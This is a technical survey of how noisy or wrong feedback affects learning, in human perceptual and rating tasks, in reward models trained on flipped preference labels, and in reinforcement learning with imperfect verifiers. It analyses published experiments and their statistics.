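Without feedback, the model reinforces its own answer, right or wrong. At 85% accuracy, it reinforces the correct answer 85% of the time and the wrong one 15% of the time, a net 70% in the correct direction. At 65% accuracy, the net figure is only 30%. Under the model, this difference is why Liu and colleagues' students needed feedback only at the lower accuracy. With a single learning rate for all four groups, the model accounted for 93% of the variation in their results.

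The learner in effect trains herself with noisy feedback, but her errors come from her current weights rather than from chance, so practice can also entrench them. If she answers "right" too often, she reinforces that answer and becomes even more likely to give it.

The bias correction limits this spiral. In Liu and colleagues' 2014 simulations of the group without feedback, the weights on the useful channels improved, but biases also developed and varied between simulated learners. Some learners improved and others got worse, as Herzog and Fahle had observed in people.

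Liu and colleagues explain why a percentage score helps by assuming that a higher score strengthens the bias correction, whose weight, w_b, rises from 0 at a score of 50% to 1 at 100%. A false score of 65% therefore keeps the correction weak, with w_b at 0.3. The model predicts that a false score of 85% would allow learning again. Herzog and Fahle did not test this, but Liu and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Shibata and colleagues in which exaggerated scores improved learning.

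The link between scores and bias correction has less support than the rest of the model. Liu and colleagues chose it to explain the benefit of block feedback, but Aberg and Herzog found that such feedback changes sensitivity and not the criterion. Liu and colleagues reply that the changes in the criterion may be too small to detect, because a stronger correction acts on a smaller bias. When they instead let the score change the learning rate, as Herzog and Fahle had proposed, their model fitted the data less well, but they tested this only within their own framework.

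The weights explain the effect of reversed feedback on the small left shift. A line pair with a tiny left shift activates nearly the same channels as one with a tiny right shift, mostly those for lines close to vertical. "Right" feedback makes these channels stronger evidence for "right". The channels respond to every item in the task, so the change adds a similar amount to u each time and pushes all answers towards "right". An evaluator would measure this as a shift in criterion, although the model stores it in the same weights that determine sensitivity.

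In the model, changes in the channel weights can therefore alter both sensitivity and the decision threshold. Sensitivity rises when the weights of channels that distinguish left from right move apart, and the threshold shifts when channels that respond to both gain weight for one answer. The simulation reproduced the order of most of Herzog and Fahle's data points and accounted for 64% of their variation, with settings that Liu and colleagues had only roughly adjusted to the data. By itself, it does not explain why a bias stored in the weights would disappear overnight.

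The model also predicts that random errors in feedback slow learning. With a flip rate of .25, the average o for the faint item is about .75 × .99 − .25 × .98, or .50. This is half the value with perfect feedback, again a factor of 1 − 2ε, so learning continues at about half the speed.

Herzog and Fahle tested only feedback that was always right, right half of the time or always wrong. The group with 20% reversed feedback in Yang and colleagues' experiment comes closest to an intermediate level. The reversals did not reduce the group's accuracy, but they affected only one kind of item.

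Random or reversed feedback lowers the model's accuracy more than it lowers people's. Given enough trials, the model's accuracy falls to chance with random feedback and towards 0% with reversed feedback. Liu and colleagues suggest that people give feedback less weight when they notice that it contradicts what they can plainly see. They did not build this into the model, but it would be simple to add, because lowering w_f makes the learner rely more on her own evidence.

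Such distrust does harm if it spreads from obvious items to difficult ones. Suppose a trainer's labels are wrong on a quarter of the obvious items and correct on the difficult ones. A rater who learns to ignore him loses the help she needs with the difficult items and gains little on the obvious ones, which she was likely to judge correctly anyway. Feedback that is wrong only on difficult items, as in Herzog and Fahle's 1999 experiment, is more dangerous because the rater has little chance of noticing the errors and good reason to trust the feedback.

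### How a threshold follows unreliable corrections

A simpler kind of model describes only the threshold. Suppose a rater changes her threshold whenever her trainer tells her she was wrong. If she had flagged the answer, she becomes slightly less suspicious, and if she had passed it, slightly more suspicious. Her threshold stops drifting when the two kinds of correction are equally frequent.

With equal numbers of faulty and sound answers, the balance point is

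H + F = 1 − m + f

where H and F are her hit and false-alarm rates, and m and f are again the miss and false-alarm rates of the feedback. She ends up flagging the same share of answers as the feedback does, even if she never tries to.

If m and f are equal, H + F is 1 and c is zero, as with perfect feedback, so random noise doesn't bias this rater at any flip rate. With m = .4 and f = .1, she flags only 35% of answers. If her d′ is 1.99, c settles at about .62, and her accuracy falls from 84% to 80%. Her c is close to the shift of .70 predicted for a learner who estimates how likely each answer is to get a positive label and flags it if that probability is above .50. Both learners become too reluctant to flag, although they use very different methods.

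Random noise still makes this rater's threshold vary more. At c = 0 and with perfect feedback, her trainer corrects her on 16% of answers. With a flip rate of .25, he corrects her on 33%, and at least half of these corrections are wrong. Her threshold moves about twice as often, but the average pull towards its proper place is no stronger. If her steps are small, the variance of the threshold roughly doubles.

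A rater's measured sensitivity falls when her threshold shifts between answers, because she treats identical evidence differently from one answer to the next. If her threshold varies with a standard deviation of .35 when the feedback is perfect and .50 when it is noisy, her measured d′ falls from 1.88 to 1.78, although faulty and sound answers look as different to her as before. The loss should disappear once the feedback stops and her threshold settles, which is another reason to test raters without feedback.

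Unreliable feedback does more harm to a rater who reacts strongly to each correction than to one who waits for a pattern. A trainer who knows that his labels are unreliable could therefore summarize a rater's results over many answers instead of correcting each one. Herzog and Fahle's observers improved about as much with block scores as with complete feedback, which suggests that summaries need not slow learning. But a rater can't tell from a single percentage whether she flags too much or too little, so she would learn more from separate figures for missed faults and false alarms.

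### From visual displays to rating text

A person who rates a language model's answers has to combine several imperfect cues, such as a doubtful date, a missing step or an overconfident tone, and may not know at first which ones matter. In the visual experiments, everyone knew from the start what to look for. People counting Xs and Os were limited mainly by how clearly they could see the grid, which feedback could not improve. A rater who does not know to check a calculation's units can learn this from a correction, and she will then catch errors she used to miss. Feedback may therefore raise sensitivity more in rating than it did in Haddara and Rahnev's task, and wrong feedback may also do more damage.

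The reweighting model can be applied to text by treating cues in the text as its channels. Correct labels would increase the weight of the cues that separate faulty from sound answers. Labels that flip at random would do so more slowly. If the trainer habitually passes long answers, weight would shift towards length, and the rater would become more lenient with all long answers, even obviously faulty ones. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments used lines and striped patches. However, the background in Petrov and colleagues' experiment was, like length, an irrelevant feature that pulled people towards one answer. Correct feedback weakened that pull without removing it.

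Rating also gives people more opportunity to respond badly to uncertainty. Suppose a rater can recognise a certain fault perfectly, but her trainer labels only 75% of answers with that fault "faulty" because he makes random errors on a quarter of his labels. She would always be right if she flagged every answer with the fault. But she might instead flag only 75% of them to match the feedback, which psychologists call probability matching. She would then be wrong about 25% of them, the same error rate as her trainer's.

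If she also mislabels a quarter of the sound answers, she has a hit rate of .75 and a false-alarm rate of .25, so her d′ is only 1.35 even though she can tell the answers apart perfectly. An evaluator could mistake this for damaged perception. Asking for her reasons or a graded rating, or telling her that some of the feedback was wrong, might reveal that she can still tell them apart.

The students in Yang and colleagues' experiment may have done something similar. When the feedback treated 80% of the small left shifts as right, they answered "right" to 76% of them at the lowest point. But students given the same feedback on medium shifts answered "right" only 52% of the time, so matching cannot fully explain the results. The medium shifts were easier to see, and the students probably relied more on what they saw.

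Clear examples can help a rater learn which cues to use. In a later experiment, Liu and colleagues found that people could improve on difficult items without feedback if easy items were mixed in. In the reweighting model, this happens because learners are usually right about easy items, so reinforcing their own answers moves the weights in the correct direction. Difficult items use the same channels, so performance on them improves too. For text, the equivalent would be training examples in which the fault is obvious and the experts agree.

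Correct feedback on easy examples doesn't cancel out wrong feedback on difficult ones, however. Herzog and Fahle's observers received correct feedback on all the medium and large shifts, and Yang and colleagues' students on all the large ones, yet both groups became less accurate on the faint left shifts. A trainer who is unsure of his labels for difficult items would do better to leave those labels out. But a rater who has practised only on obvious faults may set her threshold too high for subtle ones, so her test should include difficult items with carefully checked labels.

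Participants in the visual experiments learned within a second whether they were right, hundreds of times a day, on a task that hardly changed. An annotator, by contrast, may wait days for a review of a small sample of her work, and the items can change in the meantime, for instance when training makes a language model's wrong answers more convincing. The reviewer's comments may also affect her pay or motivation. A 1996 overview by Kluger and DeNisi, which Yang and colleagues cite, found that feedback lowered performance in more than a third of the studies it covered.

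The results on thresholds are most likely to carry over to annotation, because every rater who gives yes-or-no judgements needs a threshold, whatever the material. The finding that feedback leaves sensitivity unchanged is much less certain to carry over. An organisation could test the effects of its own feedback by randomly assigning new annotators to get feedback based on checked labels, feedback based on its ordinary labels, or no feedback. It could then test all of them on the same trusted items on the day of training and again a day later.

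## Reward models trained on noisy comparisons

Reward models are good subjects for experiments on noise because researchers can flip any share of the training labels and retrain the model from scratch, which they can't do with a person. The usual test is less satisfactory because it scores the model on held-out pairs from the same dataset, where the labels contain the same kinds of errors as the training labels.

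### What accuracy on noisy test labels measures

A reward model's test accuracy is the share of test pairs in which it gives the chosen response the higher score. If the same raters labelled the training and test pairs, this is agreement with the feedback. If the errors in the test labels are random, a developer can solve the agreement formula for the accuracy against the truth:

true accuracy = (test accuracy − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

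If a reward model's accuracy on noisy test labels is 67% and the flip rate is .25, its true accuracy is 84%. This estimate depends heavily on the flip rate, since a rate of .15 gives 74% and a rate of .30 gives 93%. A rate of .37 gives 115%, which is impossible, so either the flip rate is lower than .37 or the model has learned some of the raters' errors.

At ε = .25, the formula also doubles any difference in test accuracy, along with its margin of error.

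The estimate is too high if the model and the raters tend to err on the same pairs. If both guess at random on the same half of the pairs and get the rest right, the model's true accuracy is 75%, but the formula gives 100%.

It is safer to have experts label a few hundred test pairs and score the model against those labels. The developer can then use the formula to look for errors that the model shares with the raters. If the formula gives 84% accuracy but the experts' labels give 75%, the model errs on about 34% of the pairs that the raters mislabelled and only 22% of the others.

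### Experiments that flip a known share of labels

Shen and colleagues trained four models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four preference datasets. The table lists the share of its best test accuracy that each model kept when the researchers flipped a random 30% of the training labels.

| Dataset | OPT-350m | TinyLlama-1B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
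| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

They conclude that flips leave performance unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong, and report the same pattern on RewardBench, a separate benchmark for reward models. "Unaffected" is too strong for these figures. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so a model whose best accuracy is 70% falls to 66.5% if it keeps 95% of that accuracy, and to 55%, not far above chance, if it keeps 78.9%.

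Shen and colleagues don't say whether they also flipped test labels, but the results suggest that they did not. Flipping 30% of the test labels would by itself lower a best test accuracy of 70% to 58%, which is 83% of the best value, but 13 of the 16 models kept more than 90% of their best accuracy. The test labels still contained each dataset's original errors.

The losses are about what a smaller dataset would produce. By the rule for how much more data noisy labels require on close pairs, flipping 30% of labels at random leaves each label with 0.4², or 16%, of its information. This is like halving the dataset about 2.6 times. On SafeRLHF, each doubling of the data raised accuracy by 2.4% to 4.7% on average, so the expected loss is roughly 6% to 12%. The four models lost between 6% and 15%. Random flips reduce accuracy only a little, largely because accuracy depends so little on the amount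 of data.

HH-RLHF was the dataset least tolerant of flipped labels for three of the four models. If a quarter of its labels were already wrong, flipping a random 30% of all labels would bring the share of wrong labels to only 40%, because some flips would correct wrong labels. The exception was Llama2-7B-chat, which had been trained on part of HH-RLHF, with the original labels, during its own RLHF.

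The models' confidence changed more than their accuracy. As the flip rate rose, the probability they gave to the better response moved towards .50. This reduced their expected calibration error, which is the average difference between how confident a model is and how often it is right. On UltraFeedback, the error fell from .183 without flips to .086 with 30% flips. The model trained without flips was overconfident, and a model that fits labels with 30% random flips should never be more than 70% confident. A developer could improve calibration as much without losing accuracy by shrinking all score gaps after training.

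Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran a similar experiment on HH-RLHF with DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). Wu trained both models on 160,800 pairs, after swapping the labels of a random share of them. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels, which are also noisy. The table shows DeBERTa's results, averaged over five training runs.

| Training labels swapped | Fall in test accuracy | Test pairs ordered differently from the model without swaps |
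|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

With 10% of training labels swapped, the model reversed its ranking of 11.3% of test pairs, but its accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Its rankings must have changed from matching the test label to contradicting it on about 6.1% of pairs, and the other way on 5.2%. Some of these reversals would occur even without swaps, because two training runs on the same labels produce different models.

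Noisy test labels partly explain why Wu finds accuracy insensitive to noise. If a random 25% of the test labels are wrong, the measured fall of 4.5 points at 30% swaps corresponds to a fall of 9 points against correct labels. Wu assumes that only 10% to 15% are wrong, based on the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. However, two groups that each mislabeled 15% of pairs would agree on about 75% of them, rather than 63%, if their errors were independent.

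DeBERTa's accuracy fell to about chance when half the labels were swapped, so it must have been about 67% with no swaps. The model therefore agreed with the crowd workers more often than Anthropic's own researchers did. Either the researchers made a fair number of errors or the model had learned some of the crowd workers' habits.

As more labels were swapped, the average score gap between the chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster than accuracy. It halved with 16% of labels swapped for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. If a model matches the noisy label probabilities, a gap of 3 should halve at 15% and a very small gap at 25%. DeBERTa fits this prediction, while Gemma's gap shrank less than predicted. Wu suggests that larger models are more robust, but the two models also differ in design and training settings.

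One of Wu's results conflicts with the theory. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed what the models learned, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest gaps did little harm. In theory, reversing all the labels on close pairs should change little because raters are nearly evenly split on them, whereas reversing the clearest labels should teach the model to prefer worse responses. Consistent with the theory, flips on the clearest pairs did the most harm in Bukharin and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots. Wu doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the result needs repeating before a developer relies on it.

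Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, tested graded labels, which rate how much better one response is than another on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2 and replaced some training labels with random values from that scale. They added no noise to the test labels, and the labels in their two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, don't come from HelpSteer2's raters.

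| Training labels replaced at random | RewardBench average | RM-Bench average |
|---|---|---|
| None | .843 | .654 |
| 25% | .804 | .655 |
| 50% | .757 | .629 |
| 75% | .722 | .597 |
| 100% | .532 | .452 |

A replaced label can still favour the same response as the original, because three of the seven steps favour each response and one is a tie. Replacing 75% of labels weakens the average signal about as much as flipping 37.5% of yes-or-no labels, and the model trained with that much replacement still scored well above chance on RewardBench.

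In another condition, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels one step up or down. RewardBench averages stayed between .808 and .846, even when they moved every label. They call this noise systematic, but the direction of each move was random. One step also never reverses a preference, so the labels still indicated the right order or a tie.

Scores on parts of the benchmarks are less reliable. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the model scored .619 with half of its labels replaced but .668 with all of them replaced, even though it could learn nothing from the labels in the second case. Differences like this must come from something other than the preferences in the data, such as chance or a bias toward a certain style.

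Simulations avoid noisy test labels because the experimenter chooses the true scores. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tested small networks on uncontaminated data and reports that, with noisier training labels, the networks made worse choices, as judged by the true scores, and results varied more between runs. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), simulated raters followed the Bradley-Terry formula, which made 33.6% of the 300,000 training labels wrong. Performance followed the same trend as without noise, though less closely, and the theory predicts that noisy labels require more comparisons before the trend appears.

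Most errors in that experiment were on pairs of similar quality, as is probably true of human raters. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) produced a similar pattern for simulated robots in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* by adding noise to the true rewards before comparing them. Flipping labels at the same rate for every pair is easier to analyse, but it produces many errors on obvious pairs that a careful rater would not make.

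Larger models may do somewhat better under the same noise. Pan and colleagues trained models on flipped labels from PKU-SafeRLHF and tested them on unmodified ones. With ordinary training, Qwen2.5-7B explained 64.8% of the variation in the test labels, and the 72-billion-parameter version explained 68.6%. This comparison can't show whether the larger model tolerates noise better or would also have been better with clean labels.

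### Sorting pairs by preference strength

Real datasets don't mark which labels are wrong, so Wang and colleagues looked for the harmful pairs in HH-RLHF. They sorted the training pairs into tenths by what they call preference strength, the average margin by which their ten reward models scored the chosen response above the rejected one. They then trained a new reward model on each tenth alone and tested it on a validation set that GPT-4 had cleaned.

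| Training pairs, from lowest to highest strength | Average strength | Effect on validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | Below 0 | Made it worse |
| Next 20% | About 0 | Left it at about 50% |
| Remaining 60% | Above 0 | Raised it considerably |

Training on the strongest tenth of pairs alone did not give the best result. Wang and colleagues suggest that very clear pairs may contain simple patterns that a model can learn without learning what makes a response good. In one pair, the chosen response refuses to give out a singer's home address and the rejected one agrees to. A model could get this pair right just by favouring refusals.

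A low strength can mean that the label is wrong or that the two responses are almost equally good. In one pair with a strength of almost exactly zero, a user wanted help with a running routine and both responses asked what kind of running or programme the user wanted, so neither choice would be a mistake. The ten models' scores also contain errors, so a strength of −0.3 could belong to a mislabelled pair or to a correctly labelled close pair that the models scored wrongly. The strength of −5.86 for the pair about studying for a test is much stronger evidence of a wrong label.

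Like other model-based checks, preference strength can mislead if the models share a bias, such as favoring long responses. If GPT-4 has the same bias, training on correct labels that favor short responses would seem to lower validation accuracy. The fifth of labels with the lowest preference strength are those that most contradict the models' shared preferences, so a model trained on them alone will learn roughly the opposite preferences, whether or not the shared ones are right.

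Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, instead sorted pairs by the size of the score gap, ignoring which response the rater had chosen. They had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from HH-RLHF twelve times each. GPT-4 gave the same verdict all twelve times on fewer than 40% of the pairs in the fifth with the smallest gaps and on over 50% in the fifth with the largest. It agreed with fewer than half of the original labels in the smallest-gap fifth and with 83% in the largest-gap fifth.

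This measure identifies close pairs but not wrong labels. A pair with a gap of 5 looks equally clear whether the rater chose the better response or the worse one. By GPT-4's judgment, about 17% of the labels at the high end were wrong, and a developer who kept all pairs with large gaps would keep those errors. Using both measures helps separate errors from close calls, because a large gap that contradicts the label suggests an error, while a small gap in either direction suggests a close call.

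### Smaller gaps, wrong order and learned preferences

Noisy comparisons can shrink the gaps between a reward model's scores, make it rank close pairs in the wrong order, or train it to give higher scores for a feature such as length. Two models with the same test accuracy can differ in which of these effects they have. The table shows how a developer can tell the effects apart by training several models on different random samples of the data and comparing them on trusted labels.

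| Effect | Where the errors are | Across training samples | With more data of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller gaps | No new errors, but probabilities closer to .50 | Similar shrinkage each time | Remains |
| Wrong order among close pairs | Mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality | Different pairs each time | Decreases |
| Learned preference | On pairs where the worse response has the favoured feature | Largely the same pairs each time | Remains |

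Smaller gaps between scores are the easiest problem to correct. If the model ranks responses in the right order, the developer can scale up the scores until the model's probabilities match the trusted labels. Scaling doesn't fix misordered pairs, and it makes the model more confident in those errors.

A developer can detect a learned preference by splitting the test pairs by the suspected feature and comparing the model's accuracy on each group. Suppose the true gaps in quality follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, and the model is accurate except that it adds 1 to the score of the longer response. It is always right when the longer response is better, but when the shorter one is better, it is right only if the true gap is more than 1, which happens 62% of the time. If both cases are equally common, its overall accuracy is 81%. A model with scattered errors could also reach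 81%, but its accuracy would be similar in both groups.

If the raters who supplied the training comparisons favor longer responses, the test labels must come from judges who don't. Otherwise, errors that the reward model shares with the judges count as correct answers. The developer can also test the model for this preference directly by adding empty sentences to a response and checking whether its score rises.

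Afsharrad and colleagues tested a reward model on RM-Bench, where hard pairs set a plainly written correct answer against a more elaborate wrong one and easy pairs do the reverse. With no added noise, the model was right on 86.2% of easy pairs but only 41.8% of hard ones. Replacing 75% of the training labels lowered accuracy on easy pairs to 76.8% but hardly changed it on hard pairs, where it was 40.5%. Most of the errors on hard pairs therefore had a cause other than the added noise, probably a preference for elaborate writing.

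Random label swaps can also make a model's existing preference more prominent. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from .16 without swaps to .29 with 30% swaps. The swaps favoured neither long nor short responses, but they weakened everything the model learned from the labels, so any tendency it had from elsewhere probably accounted for more of its scores.

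Wu also reports a correlation of .39 at 50% swaps, but this is a rank correlation, while the figure of .16 is a correlation between the values themselves. At 50% swaps, the correlation between values was only .15. The rank correlation still suggests that a model trained on pure noise can order responses partly by length, although their scores barely differ.

Unlike a bias towards length, a bias towards the first response can't carry over to an ordinary reward model, because the model scores each response separately. When the order is random, the raters' bias acts as noise. If they pick the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time, pairs of similar quality lose as much signal as they would if 32% of their labels were flipped at random. Pairs with a clear difference in quality lose less, because that difference outweighs position.

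This protection fails if position is linked to something in the text. If a developer always showed the new model's answer first, the raters' preference for first answers would teach the reward model to favour the new model's style. A language model that reads both responses together and picks one can also learn the position preference directly. Showing it each pair in both orders will reveal this.

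### Strong models trained on weaker models' labels

Noisy labels can also come from a model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used small models as stand-ins for people supervising a system more capable than themselves. Its main result, as summarised in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), was that GPT-4 trained on GPT-2's labels outperformed GPT-2 on language benchmarks. The gains were smaller for reward modelling.

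Burns and colleagues compared each student with a "ceiling", the same strong model trained on correct labels:

share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has closed 50% of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. To find out whether the student had copied the teacher's errors, the researchers also measured how often the two gave the same answer, separately for items the teacher got right and items it got wrong. A good student often agrees with the teacher when the teacher is right and rarely when it is wrong.

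A student model can copy many of its teacher's errors and still become more accurate than the teacher. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) raises the question of how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% after training on a teacher with 70%. For example, out of 100 yes-or-no items, the student might agree with the teacher on 65 of the 70 that the teacher got right and 20 of the 30 that it got wrong. The student would then be right on 65 + 10 = 75 items, despite repeating two thirds of the teacher's errors. The two would agree on 85 items. If the teacher's errors were random, agreement could not exceed 70% in the long run, so the student must have learned some of the teacher's errors.

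The paper's explanation is that the two models have different knowledge. The teacher's labels indicate the task, and the student can then use knowledge that the teacher lacks. If so, a student that resembles its teacher should gain less, because it has less knowledge to add and is more likely to share the teacher's errors.

Later work on reward models found that the gains often depend on the dataset. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used Llama and Qwen3 models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters to teach ones with 8 billion. They trained the teacher on half of a preference dataset, used it to relabel the other half, and trained the student on those labels. They then tested the teacher and student on the original dataset and on other datasets about the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness.

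A Qwen3 student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on that dataset but by only 0.52 points on the RAIL dataset. Another student, trained on HelpSteer3 with a method added to preserve its original knowledge, beat its teacher by 0.33 points on HelpSteer3 and 4.69 points on UltraFeedback, but scored 2.61 points below its teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data. The smallest of these differences could be due to chance.

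The test labels came from the datasets themselves, so they were noisy too. If a random quarter of the labels in Anthropic's harmlessness data were wrong, the measured gain of 1.48 points would correspond to a gain of about 3 points on correct labels. A gain on the original dataset could also mean that the student had learned the habits of that dataset's raters better than the teacher had. Tests on other datasets help to reveal this, but a loss there could also mean that the other raters judged by different standards.

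The share of the gap recovered is a poor measure when the ceiling is barely above the teacher, because even a small improvement produces a very large percentage. One student recovered 1,537.5% of the gap on PKU-SafeRLHF, yet scored slightly below its teacher on Anthropic's harmlessness data. With a teacher at 70.0% and a ceiling at 70.1%, a student at 71.5% would have recovered 1,500% of the gap by improving on its teacher by only 1.5 points.

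## Language models trained on noisy preferences and noisy rewards

Training a language model on scores from a reward model or an automatic checker can magnify small errors in those scores, because training pushes the language model towards the highest-scoring responses, including those that the reward model overrates most. A test on random pairs only measures errors on typical responses.

Suppose the quality of a model's responses follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The reward model then orders 85% of random pairs correctly. If a developer samples 100 responses to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, that response has an average score of 2.8 but an average quality of only 2.2, because responses with errors that raise their scores are more likely to be chosen.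 The chosen response is still far better than a typical one, so random errors of this size reduce the gain from selection but don't reverse it.

A rare systematic error can do much more damage. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives 5 extra points to responses that contain a stock phrase, and one response in 1,000 contains it. The phrase appears in 0.2% of random pairs, so it lowers test accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But in a sample of 1,000 responses, there is a 63% chance that at least one contains the phrase. A response with the phrase then usually gets the highest score, although its quality is close to average.

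RLHF goes further than picking from a sample, because it makes high-scoring responses more common. If training penalizes drift from the starting model with strength β, the ideal result is that each response's probability is multiplied by e^(score/β), and the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1. The share of responses containing the phrase then rises from 0.1% to 13% if β is 1, and to 96% if β is 0.5. A reward model that is harmless under a strong penalty can therefore do serious damage when the penalty is weak.

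DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs, so it doesn't search for new responses that a reward model overrates. Wrong labels still teach the model wrong preferences, as in Im and Li's experiments with flipped pairs. Those experiments measured how well a model ranks responses it is given, but not how good the responses it writes are.

Researchers can control noise most precisely in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They can take a reliable check, such as running a program against tests, reverse a chosen share of its verdicts during training, and then evaluate the trained model with the original check.

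### How Youden's index decides the direction of learning

Most of the RLVR experiments below use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and the checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO computes each answer's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers earn a reward of 1, each has an advantage of 1.73, and the other six each have an advantage of −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

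Rad and colleagues derived how the share of wrong answers, p, changes if the checker's errors are random for each kind of answer. Let m be the probability that it rejects a correct answer and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one, so that J = 1 − m − f. In the simplest case, with one correct and one wrong way of answering, p changes at the rate

−η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. All the other factors are positive, so the sign of J alone decides the direction. If J is above 0, wrong answers become rarer until they disappear. If J is 0, their share has no tendency to rise or fall and only drifts by chance. If J is below 0, wrong answers take over. The formula also shows that a model that never answers a question correctly can't learn it this way, because p is then 1 and the rate is zero.

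Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate" because noise with a positive J slows learning but doesn't change where it ends. They estimate that training takes about twice as long at J = .5, but by their own formula this is true only when half of the answers are wrong. When most answers are right, noise also raises σ, which slows learning further. With m = f = .25, the model learns at half the clean speed when p is .5, a third when p is .1 and about a ninth when p is .01. In the final stage, cutting the remaining errors to a tenth takes about 3.2 times as many total steps with a perfect checker, but ten times as many with one that sometimes rejects correct answers. On a fixed budget, the noisy run may therefore never catch up with the clean one.

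The prediction about the endpoint also assumes no penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a penalty, the share of wrong answers settles between its starting value and zero, at a level that depends on J, so noise lowers the final accuracy no matter how long training lasts.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B without such a penalty on 10,239 Python problems. They randomly reversed some of the verdicts and repeated each condition five times, with each run going through the problems twice. The table shows how many of 594 new problems the model solved on its first attempt. Before training, it solved about 12.8%.

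| J | Wrong programs accepted (f) | Correct programs rejected (m) | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the sign of J in every row. The experiment stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind, so it doesn't show whether noisy training eventually catches up.

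In the two rows with J = 0.3, accepting wrong programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones. Rad and colleagues connect this result to their formulas for the final stage of training, but under those formulas a checker that never rejects correct answers should do better, and here it did worse. The early stage explains the result better. When 87% of answers are wrong, a checker that accepts most of them gives many undeserved rewards, which raises σ. According to the rate formula, the model then learns less than half as fast as with the checker whose only errors are rejecting correct programs.

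The collapse at J = −0.1 is harder to explain. The model got worse, as the formula predicts, but it should have done so only about a fifteenth as fast as it improves with a perfect checker. Instead, it lost almost everything in the same number of steps. Rad and colleagues suggest that it began to write programs that exceeded the length limit. These automatically got no reward, which may have pushed J further below zero.

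### When an imperfect checker is good enough

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that models can tolerate a good deal of noise. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and tested it on 90 others. Each problem has three tests, and the score is the average share of tests passed, with a penalty of 0.25 for a response without properly marked code. In the main experiment, each time a problem came up, a new random draw decided whether to reverse the results of all 16 attempts at it.

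| Chance of reversal | Best score in training, average over runs |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | .487 |
| 0% | .900 |
| 10% | .894 |
| 20% | .896 |
| 30% | .880 |
| 40% | .817 |
| 50% | .599 |

A run's best score can overstate its performance when its scores fluctuate, so Plesner and colleagues also compared the runs at two fixed points late in training. The average drop in score was less than 1 percentage point at the tested noise rates up to 20% and about 2 points at 30%. These estimates are imprecise because each setting had only three to six runs. At 20% noise, the 95% interval ranges from a drop of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

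A second experiment set the two error rates separately. The table shows the best scores, from a single random seed.

| Correct results reversed | 5% of failures reversed | 15% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | .892 | .906 | .905 | .887 | .878 |
| 15% | .900 | .899 | .893 | .896 | .886 |
| 30% | .900 | .893 | .869 | .875 | .864 |
| 40% | .891 | .901 | .895 | .851 | .823 |
| 50% | .896 | .860 | .888 | .843 | .781 |

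The bottom-right cell has the most surprising result. Both error rates are 50%, so J is 0 and the test results carry no information, yet the model scored .781, far above its untrained score of .487. This is possible because the noise never affected the penalty for missing code, so the model could still learn to finish its program and mark it as code. Many early responses had run out of space before they contained any code, so learning this alone could raise the score considerably. The result therefore doesn't show that a model can learn to program correctly from random test results.

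The same 50% error rates gave only .599 in the first experiment, where each group of attempts either kept its true results or had them all reversed. A reversed group rewards bad programs. In the second experiment, one random draw decided whether all passes in a group became failures, and another decided whether all failures became passes. Half of the time, only one of these changes happened, so every program in the group got the same result. Only the penalty then distinguished the responses, which may have made the format easier to learn, but the difference is between single runs and could also be partly luck.

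The second table can't show which kind of error is worse. Plesner and colleagues prove that swapping the two error rates doesn't change the distribution of advantages among responses that contain code. The results for error rates of 50% and 15% in the two possible orders are .860 and .886, and this difference is therefore not evidence that one kind of error is worse.

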